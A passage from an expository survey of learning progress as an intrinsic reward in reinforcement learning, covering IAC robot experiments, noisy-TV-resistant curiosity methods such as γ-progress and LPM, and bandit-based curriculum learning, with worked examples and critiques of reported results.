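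For example, let τ and θ both be 2, and let a region's errors be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, from oldest to newest. The earlier mean is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8, and the current mean is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5, so progress is 0.3. In an unlearnable region, the errors might be 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The means are about 0.73 and 0.70, so progress is only 0.03, whereas comparing just the first two errors would give 0.4. Smoothing reduces these false signs of progress but doesn't eliminate them.

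To choose an action, the robot samples possible actions and uses its current sensor readings to find the region each would fall into. It assumes that each region will yield as much progress next time as it did most recently, and picks the action with the highest expected progress. According to the general description of the method, the robot typically acts at random instead 35% of the time. Without random actions, it might never return to a region with low measured progress.

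Splitting a region reintroduces some of the mixing problem. Both new regions inherit their parent's list of errors, so that the robot can measure progress in them immediately. If the parent contained an easy activity and a hard one, the easy region's new errors will be lower than its inherited average, and the robot will seem to be improving there even if it has learned nothing. In the hard region, it will seem to be getting worse. With the usual settings, this distortion lasts until the robot has made 41 new predictions in a region.

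### A simulated robot and its toy

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot with two wheels, which shared a room with a toy. At each step the robot set the speed of each wheel and the frequency of a sound, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicted how far away the toy would be next. The sound determined how the toy behaved:

| Sound | What the toy did | How hard its distance was to predict |
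|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | Moved at random | Impossible |
| 0.34 to 0.66 | Stopped moving | Learnable, but dependent on both wheel speeds |
| 0.67 to 1 | Jumped to the robot | Easy, always close to zero |

The robot had no prior information about these zones or about how the sound setting differed from the wheel speeds. For the first 250 actions it had only one region and made all kinds of sound equally often. It then split that region by sound and concentrated on the high, easy sounds. Once its errors there stopped falling, it moved to the middle sounds and began to vary its wheel speeds. It made the low, unlearnable sounds very rarely in both stages. In the region with random toy movements, the error rose to a plateau and stayed there, so the robot measured no progress.

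The experiment compared the IAC robot with one that acted at random and one that always chose the action with the largest expected error. Every 100 actions, the researchers froze each robot's model and tested it on a separate set of examples from the middle zone. The random robot did better at first because a third of its actions fell in that zone, while the IAC robot was still busy with the easy sounds. After about 3,000 actions, the IAC robot switched to sounds in the middle zone, spent 85% of its time on them, and soon overtook the random robot. The error-seeking robot spent its time on uninteresting situations.

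Across 100 runs, Oudeyer and colleagues found that the IAC robot's error stopped improving after 4,583 actions on average, about 2.6 times faster than the random robot's, which took 11,980. In a typical run, the IAC robot's final error was also slightly lower, at about 0.090 compared with 0.096. But if the robot had time for only 2,000 actions, acting at random would have been better.

### A robot dog on a play mat

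The second experiment used a Sony AIBO, a physical robot that looks like a small dog. The researchers put it on a baby's play mat with toys, including one it could bite and one it could bash. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite, using five numbers to control these movements. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to learn to predict all three readings, and it didn't initially know that biting works only when it faces something it can bite.

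Each action took about a second, and a run lasted nearly a day. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot took up its activities in this order:

1. It acted at random.
2. It just looked around.
3. It tried to bite in all directions.
4. It bashed in all directions.
5. It looked around the area of one object.
6. It bit the toy that it could bite.
7. It bashed the toy that it could bash.

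Other runs differed in detail, and there wasn't time to repeat the experiment hundreds of times. The researchers therefore recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the play mat on them, and ran the algorithm 200 times on this model. In 34% of these runs, the simulated robot first only looked around, and later began to bite and bash, each aimlessly at first and then at the right toy. It reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of repeated successful bashing in 78% of them. Biting usually came before bashing.

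The activities come in this order because looking takes two numbers to control, biting three and bashing four, so each activity takes more examples to learn than the one before. Oudeyer and colleagues see a parallel with infants, who also tend to develop skills in a common order, with individual exceptions, but they stress that the system isn't a model of human development.

The play mat experiment is weaker evidence for the method's efficiency than the simulation, because Oudeyer and colleagues don't report how often a random or error-seeking robot would have succeeded at biting and bashing. They argue that random actions would rarely produce any result, which is plausible, but we can't tell from it how much of the success came from following learning progress. The play mat also had no deliberate source of noise, although people walking past could set off the swing sensor.

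### A harder test

*R-IAC* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2009) tested IAC on a simulated robot with two arms, one of which had a camera at its end. Depending on how the robot held its arms, the camera showed the other hand, randomly moving clouds through a window, or a blank wall. Only the hand offered much to learn, and most random arm positions pointed the camera at the wall. Over 30 simulations of 100,000 actions each, IAC was only slightly better than random exploration.

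Baranes and Oudeyer identify two causes. IAC always chooses the region with the most progress, so if it cuts a uniform activity in half, it tends to explore one half and neglect the other. It also keeps splitting regions, so the robot concentrates on smaller and smaller parts of what it could learn.

The revised version, R-IAC, chooses regions with a probability that increases with their learning progress, and it keeps monitoring large regions after splitting them. It also places each cut where the two sides differ most in learning progress, whereas the original rule uses only outcomes. 10% of the time, it picks a region by progress and then the action with the largest expected error within that region. The R-IAC robot spent about three times as long as the others with its camera near the hand, and it learned to predict the hand's position much more accurately. How an agent divides up its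 experience can apparently matter as much as whether it follows progress.

### What the method costs and assumes

Oudeyer and colleagues estimate that three million examples of 20 numbers each, or about 34 days on the play mat, would take up roughly 230 megabytes. Finding the right expert takes about 17 comparisons, and finding the nearest example takes another 250, so a personal computer of the time could make a prediction and learn from it in a few milliseconds. The examples need so little memory only because each one is so small. Raw video from the colour camera in the first section, at 90 megabytes a second, would fill the same memory in less than three seconds.

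Estimating progress takes very little memory, since the robot needs only the last 41 errors in each region. Most of the memory goes to the examples that the experts use. Baranes and Oudeyer limit each region to 250 examples and state that total memory grows only logarithmically with experience. That seems too optimistic, because the smallest regions split when they are full instead of discarding anything, so together they still hold every example. An agent with a fixed memory would eventually have to stop splitting regions and start deleting old examples.

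The method also relies on several simplifying assumptions:

- **Nearby rewards.** The robot considers only the progress it expects from its next action. It won't cross a dull corridor to reach an interesting room.
- **No lasting effects.** On the play mat, the robot waited for the toys to come to rest before it acted again, so one action didn't change the result of the next.
- **Simple, comparable readings.** The researchers gave the robot a ready-made detector for tagged objects. They leave open how to compare progress between activities that need different kinds of representation, where an error of 0.1 may not mean the same thing.

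### Progress in place of visit counts

IAC avoids re-testing the model on old data. *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) describes a setting in which re-testing is practical. The agent moves between a limited number of states and learns a table of where each action leads from each state, so it can keep a short history for each combination of state and action and re-test the model on that history alone.

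Two established exploration methods rely on counting visits. R-MAX treats an action as unknown until the agent has tried it m times in a given state. Until then, the agent plans as if the action would earn the highest possible reward, which encourages it to try the action. The Bayesian exploration bonus adds β/(1 + n) to the reward after n visits, where β is a constant. Both methods assume that each visit makes the model more reliable, whatever the agent observed. Lopes and colleagues also calculate that the safe value of m could exceed a million even for a world with ten states and five actions.

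They replace the count with an estimate of progress, ζ (zeta). In their version of R-MAX, the agent plans as follows:

- if ζ is at least m, assume the highest possible reward
- if ζ is below m, use the ordinary reward

Here m is a threshold on progress instead of visits. In the second method, the bonus becomes β/(1 + 1/√ζ). Lopes and colleagues prove that in an unchanging world the expected progress shrinks in proportion to 1/n², so 1/√ζ grows in proportion to n. So where counting visits would have worked, the new bonus shrinks at about the same rate as the old one.

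To estimate ζ, the agent measures how much its last k experiences of an action improved its model (k is 10 in the experiments). It uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one outcome from the history, fits the model to the rest, measures the loss on the missing outcome, and repeats this for every outcome. The average loss estimates the model's error on new data. The agent calculates this average once without the last k experiences and once with them, then subtracts the second result from the first. It then adds a safety margin based on how widely the individual losses vary. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the bonus as using the change in both the mean and the variance of the prediction error.

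Lopes and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, their version of R-MAX explores efficiently. With high probability, the number of steps on which its plan is clearly worse than the best one grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. They call the proof a "sanity check" because it covers only finite worlds with fixed rules, and they designed the method for worlds whose rules change.

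The safety margin also causes trouble when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to one place 80% of the time and to another the other 20%. Even with a perfect model, the losses are 0.22 and 1.61 nats, and their standard deviation stays at about 0.55 however often the agent tries the action. Unless the threshold is higher than the margin, the agent will treat this action as unknown forever, like an agent stuck watching a noisy TV.

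The experiments used a grid of 25 states with a goal, some penalties and some states where actions had unreliable effects. Lopes and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs:

| Condition | Count-based methods | Progress-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prior knowledge | Found the best route | Found it without that knowledge, in moderately more steps |
| Wrong prior knowledge | Failed to find the best route | Found it |
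| One state on the best route changed after 900 steps | Did not recover | Explored again and adapted |

In the last condition, the count-based agents had already visited the state often enough to treat it as known, and no new outcome could lower the count. The progress-based agents used the outcomes themselves to estimate progress. After the change, the old model predicts the latest outcomes badly and the updated model predicts them better, so comparing the two models on the same data shows new progress. The cross-validation estimate responds less directly. The surprising outcomes appear only in the second of its two averages, so they can make progress look negative at first, but they also make the losses vary more, which raises the safety margin and can make the agent explore again.

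An IAC robot would probably react more slowly to such a change. Its errors in the affected region would jump, its measured progress would turn negative, and it would avoid the region except when it acted at random. Its nearest-neighbour expert would also keep using examples from before the change, because the robot never deletes them.

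## Does learning progress keep exploring agents away from noise?

The IAC robots learned from a few sensor readings at a time. A small colour image of 160 by 120 pixels contains 57,600 numbers, and IAC would have to divide a robot's experience according to the value of one of them. The brightness of a single pixel reveals very little about which room the robot is in, so these divisions would rarely separate easy activities from hard ones.

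If an agent's neural network learns to predict images without dividing them into regions, the agent could measure progress by saving a copy of the network, training the network further, and comparing the errors of the two versions. But a single training step changes a large network only slightly, and the change depends partly on which examples the agent trained on. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid world, the agent rewarded for one-step progress learned less than one that moved at random. Researchers have since developed steadier measures of progress and tested them against rewards that don't use progress.

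### Rewards that don't measure progress

The simplest of these rewards is prediction error, which leads to the noisy TV problem. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) is meant to avoid this by measuring the error on learned features of an image instead of its pixels. A network learns the features by being trained to identify which action the agent took between two successive images. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help identify the action, so the features tend to leave them out.

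This filter fails when the agent's own actions have unpredictable results. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, tested ICM in mazes where the agent sees only what is in front of it, so turning reveals parts of the room it could not have predicted. The features must still represent the room's layout, because the layout makes turns easy to recognise. The ICM agent therefore kept earning rewards for turning around. It clearly outperformed an agent without intrinsic rewards in mazes of three and four rooms, but had almost no advantage in a maze of six.

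Random network distillation (RND) rewards unfamiliar observations. A network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce them. The second network's error is small for familiar observations and large for new ones, so RND works as a rough visit counter. How well it works depends on its input. In the grid world, Bhaskara and Wang report that an agent using RND on its position finished with an error of 2.22 on the learnable half, slightly better than random wandering. An agent using RND on the pixels finished at 6.84, nearly as bad as the surprise seeker, because static keeps producing new images.

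A third approach trains several world models and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree. In principle, the models should all learn to predict the average of a random outcome, so their predictions for static should eventually agree. But in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) found that the predictions of three models didn't converge for an object moving at random. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) notes that any quantity a model can't identify from its inputs also behaves like noise to that model.

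*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* describes the Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA), which predicts how variable each outcome is and subtracts this estimate from the prediction error. Until the estimate is accurate, noise can still attract the agent. Other methods, including EDT and EME, reward an agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited in the same episode.

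### Comparing a model with its past

In δ-progress (delta-progress), the agent compares its current model with the one it had δ training updates earlier, using the same observation for both:

reward = loss of the model from δ updates ago − loss of the current model

If δ is too small, the two models are nearly identical and the agent may give up on anything that takes a long time to learn. If δ is too large, the agent keeps earning rewards for learning that has already finished. A large δ also requires a lot of memory, because the agent must store every version of the network from the last δ updates. Kim and colleagues found values above 3 impractical.

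Their alternative, γ-progress (gamma-progress), uses a slowly moving average of the network's past weights as the old model. After each training update, the agent adjusts the old weights:

old weights ← γ × old weights + (1 − γ) × new weights

Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995, so the old model moves 0.05% of the way towards the current one at each update. The old model is a running average of past weights with a mean age of about 2,000 updates, but the agent stores only one extra network. Once learning stops, the old model gradually catches up and the reward fades.

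The researchers tested this in a virtual room, where the agent stood in the centre and could turn to watch one of the four corners at a time. In the mixed room, one corner contained a still object, one an object moving back and forth, and one an object moving at random. The fourth contained an animate behaviour, such as one object chasing another or an object that hid when the agent looked at it. In the noisy room, three corners contained random motion and the fourth an animate behaviour. The researchers repeated the test with eight animate behaviours and measured the final accuracy of the world model, defined as one divided by its loss. The table gives the average accuracy relative to an agent that turned at random.

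| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room |
|---|---|---|
| γ-progress | 7.83 | 13.79 |
| δ-progress, with δ = 1 | 2.20 | 2.46 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 |

In the noisy room, the three agents whose rewards ignore progress all did worse than an agent that turned at random. The agent that sought prediction error fixated on random motion in all eight tests, the disagreement agent in seven, and the RND agent in four. Neither progress agent fixated on it in any test. But in seven of the eight tests, the δ-progress agent showed no clear preference for the animate behaviour, because its old and new models were too similar.

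The results favour comparing the current model with an older version rather than a recent one, but they don't show that averaging is necessary. Kim and colleagues didn't test an agent that keeps one saved copy of its model and replaces it every 2,000 updates, which would take no more memory than γ-progress. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The standard errors on the two γ-progress scores are 3.57 and 5.29, and the error bars in the main plots come from the best five of ten runs. The world model received object positions from the simulator, and information about which objects affected each other, so it never had to learn from pixels.

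### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) introduces Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), a method for agents that learn from pixels, and cites evidence from Ten and colleagues that people monitor their own progress. LPM replaces the old network with a prediction of how large that network's error would have been.

An LPM agent has two networks besides the one that chooses its actions. The dynamics model is its world model, and predicts the next image from the current image and action. The error model predicts how badly the previous version of the dynamics model would have done. The agent measures errors as the logarithm of the mean squared error over all the pixels, and its intrinsic reward is:

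reward = predicted log error of the previous version − actual log error of the current version

The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. It acts, observes the next image and measures the dynamics model's error.
2. It adds the experience to a replay buffer, and adds the error, with the image and action that led to it, to a short queue. The queue held 100 errors in the maze experiment.
3. It calculates the reward and uses it to improve its choice of actions. The reward is zero until the queue is full.
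4. After every N steps, it trains the dynamics model on the replay buffer and the error model on the queue. The errors in the queue come from before this update, so the error model learns how well the older version performed.

Suppose the error model predicts an error of 0.08 when the agent opens a door, and the updated dynamics model has an error of 0.04. The reward is ln 0.08 − ln 0.04, or about 0.69. When the agent watches a screen of static, the average reward is close to zero.

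Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio of the two errors. Reducing an error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 earns the same reward as reducing it from 0.8 to 0.4. This helps an agent notice small but important details in large images, though it could also keep rewarding the agent for tiny improvements in predicting a scene it already predicts almost perfectly.

The error model resembles the confidence module in Schmidhuber's 1991 system and has a similar weakness, because its mistakes affect the reward. When the agent first enters a new room, the error model has not been trained on any errors from that room. If it predicts a much smaller error than the agent makes, the agent receives a penalty for its first sight of the room.

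LPM also loses one advantage of keeping a saved copy of the network. The saved and current versions can make predictions for the same random image, so an unusually easy or hard image affects both errors. LPM instead compares the current error on one image with an average learned from earlier images, so an unusually easy image earns a reward and an unusually hard one a penalty, although these should cancel out over time.

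### How well LPM performed

Hou and colleagues first measured the rewards on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the predictable case, an image of a 0 was always followed by the same image. In the random case, a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both cases fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400 steps and were temporarily higher for the random case, while EDT's were higher for the random case throughout. This shows that the LPM reward fades on noise, but not how an agent guided by that reward would behave.

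The next test used a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall displayed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph instead of the maze when it stood still. Each method had ten runs, and the agents received rewards only for exploring.

LPM visited the most places in both noisy versions of the maze, averaging 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the random photographs. EDT visited the most in the version without noise, averaging 1,276, but LPM was almost tied with it, since LPM's overall average of 1,347.6 implies about 1,269 places there. Across all three versions, LPM averaged 95 more places than the second-best method, a lead of 7.6%. That lead is modest, given that LPM visited about 165 more places with the noisy wall than without noise. There is no obvious reason why noise should help, so differences of this size may be partly due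 to chance.

The trade-off is clearer in a simulation of a car that must build momentum to climb a hill. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many bins the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control let the agent trigger random observations. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
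|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Without noise, four other methods explored more than LPM. With noise, LPM explored the most, but its lead over ensemble disagreement was only six percentage points, and its results had a standard deviation of almost 15. LPM's main advantage here is that noise hardly affected it.

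In the Atari experiments, agents also received the game's own score as a reward. Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to each game, and in the noisy versions these actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise but scored nothing with noise.

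Two further tests had no added noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where points are very rare, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed more than 40 million to reach a comparable score. LPM's intrinsic reward had been declining but rose sharply when the agent found a new area, so any initial penalty for unfamiliar rooms did not stop it from exploring. In a small maze with deadly lava, LPM and ICM performed about equally well.

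### What the theorem proves

The abstract of *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (ICLR 2026) calls the LPM reward "a monotone indicator" of information gain. A monotone relationship would mean that a larger information gain always comes with a larger reward, but the paper's main theorem is weaker than that.

It describes an agent that has prior beliefs about the best settings θ for its network and then sees some data D. It assumes that the probability of the data depends on θ only through the mean squared error (MSE):

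log p(D | θ) = −c × log MSE(θ) + constant

Here c is a positive number. The formula holds for independent Gaussian noise if each model sets its noise level to match its own errors, in which case c is half the number of observations. The theorem defines the reward as the average log error under the agent's prior beliefs, minus the log error of the best-fitting model. It then proves that:

reward ≥ information gain / c

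By assumption, c times the reward equals the log-likelihood of the best-fitting model minus the average log-likelihood under the prior. The first term is at least the average log-likelihood under the posterior, and by Jensen's inequality, the second is at most log p(D). So c times the reward is at least the posterior average minus log p(D), which equals the information gain.

Keeping the parts that the two inequalities discard gives an exact formula:

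c × reward = information gain + KL(prior ‖ posterior) + (best log-likelihood − posterior average)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from information gain. Both extra terms can rise while the information gain falls. Suppose c is 1 and the agent is considering two models:

| Prior belief in the better model | Errors of the two models | Information gain | Reward |
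|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.19 nats | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.0001 and 1 | 0.11 nats | 0.92 |

The second agent gains less information but receives a larger reward, so the relationship isn't monotone.

The bound also offers little protection against noise. It guarantees that an agent that learns a lot will earn a large reward, but avoiding the noisy TV requires a guarantee that an agent that learns little will earn little. The theorem provides this only when the information gain is exactly zero, in which case the reward is also zero. For a different reward, based on log loss and fixed test data, *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) proves that a purely random source can yield only a limited total reward.

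The reward in the theorem also differs from the one an LPM agent receives. The agent's error model averages over past observations, not over prior beliefs about networks, and its dynamics model hasn't yet trained on the newest image. The agent's reward can therefore be negative, which is impossible in the theorem.

A second theorem is supposed to show that the agent needs an error model. According to the theorem, if the agent compared its current model with a single old one, the reward could be negative even though the agent had gained information. That can happen only if the old model fits the data better than the new one. Hou and colleagues recommend using the best-fitting model as the new one, which would rule this out, although a trained network may only come close to the best fit.

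The argument is still partly right. If the old model happens to fit best, the reward is zero even when the agent's beliefs have changed, which breaks the bound. Averaging prevents this. But Hou and colleagues don't report a version of LPM that uses a saved network instead of an error model, so we can't tell how much the error model contributes to the results.

### Progress and information gain

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, find a closer relationship in a simpler setting. They study experiments in which each result depends on the agent's action and some hidden facts, but not on the previous result. Guesses in the code-breaking game Mastermind are an example. For an ideal Bayesian agent in this setting:

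expected learning progress = information gain + a gap that is never negative

Here learning progress means how much better the agent predicts an observation after learning from it. For the coin toss in the second section, learning progress was 0.288 nats and information gain was 0.193, a gap of 0.095. The gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but so does the information gain. By contrast, expected surprise equals information gain plus the irreducible noise, which never shrinks.

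Elmoznino and colleagues also propose measuring how much an observation improves the agent's predictions of everything that comes after it. On average, this improvement can't exceed the information gain, so the two measures give an upper and a lower limit. They calculated both with a sequence model that learns from the examples in its input without changing its weights, which avoids retraining a network for every reward.

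In ordinary Mastermind, agents rewarded for surprise did about as well as those rewarded for progress. In a second version, whenever a guess contained one particular colour, the game replaced that colour with a random one before giving feedback. Agents rewarded for surprise then did worse than random guessing, while both progress measures remained effective. However, the theory shows that in environments where each state depends on the last, such as a maze, no reward based on a limited number of the sequence model's predictions can match information gain in every case.

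*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. The agent can either find out at the start whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display that shows random digits and colours. Rewards for surprise make it choose the display, even though it already knows the probabilities behind the display and so has nothing to learn from it. The paper also shows that some rewards based on information gain can favour an inferior way of exploring. Total information gain over time avoids this fault when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent values later gains as much as early ones.

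### Competing methods

Blad and colleagues measure progress using changes to a network's weights instead of comparing errors. Training on an observation pushes each weight up or down. Their method, Gradient-Momentum Coupling (GMC), keeps a running average of these pushes, called the momentum, and gives an observation a high score if it pushes strongly on weights that have recently been moving in a consistent direction. Noise pushes the weights in different directions each time, so its effects tend to cancel out in the average.

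One experiment tested GMC on four groups of images in which 0%, 50%, 67% or 75% of the label information was random. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent most of its time on the noisiest group, and its average loss during training was 23% higher than if it had chosen groups at random. GMC divided its time almost evenly, so it didn't favor noisy images, but it didn't avoid them either. A simpler reward, the change in each group's average loss, also kept the agent from favoring noise, but it was unstable and led to slower learning.

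When Blad and colleagues replaced ICM's prediction error with GMC, the agent could still solve the six-room maze. They expect LPM might help there too, but they didn't test it because its second network would have made the comparison less direct.

Bhaskara and Wang's agent earns rewards for error above its estimate of the noise, which it should still be able to reduce, whereas an LPM agent earns rewards for error it has recently reduced. A separate network, the critic, estimates the noise. The critic learned quickly because predicting the size of an error is easier than predicting 200 pixels. After 400 of the 35,000 steps, its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half of the grid, compared with 43% for random wandering and 95% for an agent that knew the noise level from the start. Bhaskara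 and Wang didn't test LPM either, and they haven't yet tried their method outside the grid world.

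## How can learning progress divide training time among tasks?

A robot that can practise reaching, pushing and stacking has to decide how much time to give each. If it divides its time equally, it will keep practising reaching long after mastering it, and it will spend a third of its time on stacking even before it can pick anything up. If it instead measures its progress on each task, it can use that progress as the reward for choosing the task.

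Choosing tasks by learning progress is a bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and sees only the payouts of the machines he plays. He has to favour the machine that seems best while trying the others often enough to find out if he is wrong.

In the simplest version, the average payouts never change, so the gambler can rely on his whole record of past plays. Learning progress does change, because it stops once the robot has mastered a task. Suppose the robot's success rate at reaching rises by 10 percentage points in each of its first ten sessions, from 0 to 100%. After 20 sessions its average payoff is still 5 points a session, although another session would bring no progress. Payoffs can also rise. Stacking yields no progress until the robot can grasp, so a robot that gave up on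 stacking early could miss when it became learnable. Because the payoffs change over time, this is a nonstationary bandit problem, and the robot has to give old payoffs less weight and keep retrying tasks that once yielded no progress.

### Three rounds of EXP3

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, chose training tasks with a variant of EXP3, a bandit algorithm that doesn't assume fixed payouts. Each task i has a weight wᵢ, which starts at zero and determines how likely the learner is to draw the task:

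probability of task i = e^(wᵢ) / (sum of e^(wⱼ) over all tasks j)

The learner draws a task, trains on it, and receives a reward r for its progress. It then changes the weight of that task only:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η × r / (probability of task i)

Here η is the step size. The table shows three rounds for the robot with η set to 0.3. Each task starts with a probability of one third.

| Round | Task drawn | Reward | Reward ÷ probability | Reaching | Pushing | Stacking |
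|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaching | 0.8 | 2.40 | 50.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| 2 | Pushing | 0.5 | 2.03 | 42.0% | 37.6% | 20.4% |
| 3 | Reaching | −0.6 | −1.43 | 32.1% | 44.0% | 23.9% |

In the first round, the weight for reaching rises by 0.3 × 2.40 = 0.72. Since e^0.72 is about 2.05, the new probability of reaching is 2.05/(2.05 + 1 + 1), or 50.7%. In the second round, pushing earns a smaller reward, but its weight rises by 0.61, almost as much, because the reward is divided by the probability of drawing pushing, which was only one in four. This division makes up for infrequent draws, so on average each weight grows as if the robot had tried every task in every round. By the third round, progress at reaching has slowed and the robot shifts towards pushing.

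The negative reward comes from rescaling. Graves and colleagues compared each raw reward with a sample of earlier ones. They set it to −1 if it fell in the bottom fifth, +1 if it fell in the top fifth, and a value in between otherwise.

Plain EXP3 is designed to earn nearly as much reward as always choosing the single task that was best over the whole history. Because the best task in a curriculum keeps changing, Graves and colleagues used a version called EXP3.S, which shares some weight among the tasks after each round so that a rarely chosen task can become likely again. They also drew 5% of tasks uniformly at random. Their step size was 0.001, so the probabilities shifted far more slowly than in the table.

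### The first progress-based curricula

Graves and colleagues defined the payoff as progress divided by the time needed to process the exercise. Their simplest progress measure, prediction gain, is the drop in loss on a batch of examples after the network has trained on that same batch. They show that, on average, it equals true progress on the task plus a term for how much the change to the network varies between examples. If one example raises the weight of a connection and the next lowers it by the same amount, the network learns nothing overall, but each step still lowers the loss on the example just used. Prediction gain is therefore biased towards noisy tasks. Measuring the drop on a second batch from the same task removes this bias but adds random variation.

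Another measure rewarded growth in the information that the network's weights contain. This can be compatible with compression progress, even though compression progress penalizes a longer model, because Graves and colleagues trained these networks to keep the combined description of model and data short. The model should therefore grow most on examples where its growth saves even more bits on the data.

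They tested the method on three sets of tasks, with ten runs for each measure. In one set, a network had to repeat a sequence of random bits a given number of times. The sequence length and the number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, which made 169 tasks. A network that trained only on the hardest task learned nothing. With the growth measure, the network solved that task about twice as fast as when tasks were chosen uniformly at random, but some of the other measures did much worse than random choice. On 20 kinds of simple question about short stories, prediction gain improved both the speed of learning and the number of kinds mastered. Its unbiased counterpart helped less, so the extra variation may have done more harm than the bias.

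Graves and colleagues call choosing tasks uniformly at random "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggest that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest also produce the largest changes to its weights, so even random choice concentrates learning on those tasks to some extent.

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Teacher" program that gives a "Student" network the tasks where the Student's learning curve is steepest. Matiisen and colleagues report that the Teacher matched or beat carefully hand-made curricula for adding decimal numbers and for navigating in the video game *Minecraft*. With the Teacher, the Student solved a maze that it could not solve by practising on that maze alone, and it learned about ten times faster than when subtasks were drawn uniformly.

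### Returning to forgotten tasks

Matiisen's Teacher also chose tasks on which the Student was getting worse. A neural network that trains on one task can lose its skill at another, and if tasks were chosen for the largest improvement, the network would not practice the one it is forgetting. Choosing tasks by absolute learning progress, the size of the change regardless of its direction, returns the network to that task.

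Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used this measure to train a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. It could practise reaching, pushing, picking up and placing, and stacking, and it could also waste time on cubes that it could never reach. These ready-made groups of goals, or modules, do the job that regions did for the IAC robots. In a tenth of its attempts, the robot tested itself on a random module without any exploratory movements. It used these tests to measure its competence progress in each module, and chose modules with this probability:

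probability of module i = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |progress in i| / (sum of |progress| over all modules)

N is the number of modules and ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose N is 4 and ε is 0.2. The robot has improved by 0.3 at pushing and worsened by 0.1 at stacking. Its success rate stays at 100% for reaching and at 0% for moving the unreachable cube. It will choose pushing 65% of the time, stacking 25%, and the other two 5% each. If it ignored negative progress, it would choose stacking only 5% of the time.

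The robot used the same probabilities to decide which skill to train on when it replayed old experiences. It could do this because a movement made while trying to push a cube can also teach it about reaching. Colas and colleagues found that this robot coped better with impossible goals, forgetting and changes to its body than one that chose modules at random. Here, the absolute value of learning progress only directs practice. If it were used as a reward, the agent would also be rewarded for forgetting a skill and relearning it.

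### Choosing a way to behave

A bandit can also choose among ways of behaving within a single task. *Adapting Behaviour for Learning Progress* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) applied this to agents that play Atari games. Before each game, the bandit set how randomly the agent would act, how often it would repeat its last action, or how optimistic it would be about uncertain outcomes. The ideal payoff would be the improvement in the agent's expected score, or return, after it learned from that game. Measuring this would require testing the agent before and after every update, so the bandit used the game's score instead. Schaul and colleagues argue that a few unusually good games tend to come before a lasting improvement.

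They had another reason for using returns instead of differences in returns. If an agent's score rises by ten points every hour, the difference is always ten, so the payoff looks stationary. But the agent must be changing a great deal to keep improving at that rate, and another way of behaving may now suit it better. Raw scores keep rising, so the bandit can detect that its old data are out of date. Using returns instead of differences doesn't change how the options rank at any one moment, because taking the difference subtracts the same current score from every option.

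The bandit compares each score with the average over a recent window of games, and gives each behaviour a preference:

preference = (½ + number of games at or above average) / (1 + number of games)

A behaviour that beat the average in six of nine games has a preference of 0.65, and one that the agent has not tried within the window has a preference of 0.5. The bandit shortens the window when a shorter one would have predicted the latest score better. This removes old results, so the preferences for behaviours the agent has not tried recently move back to 0.5.

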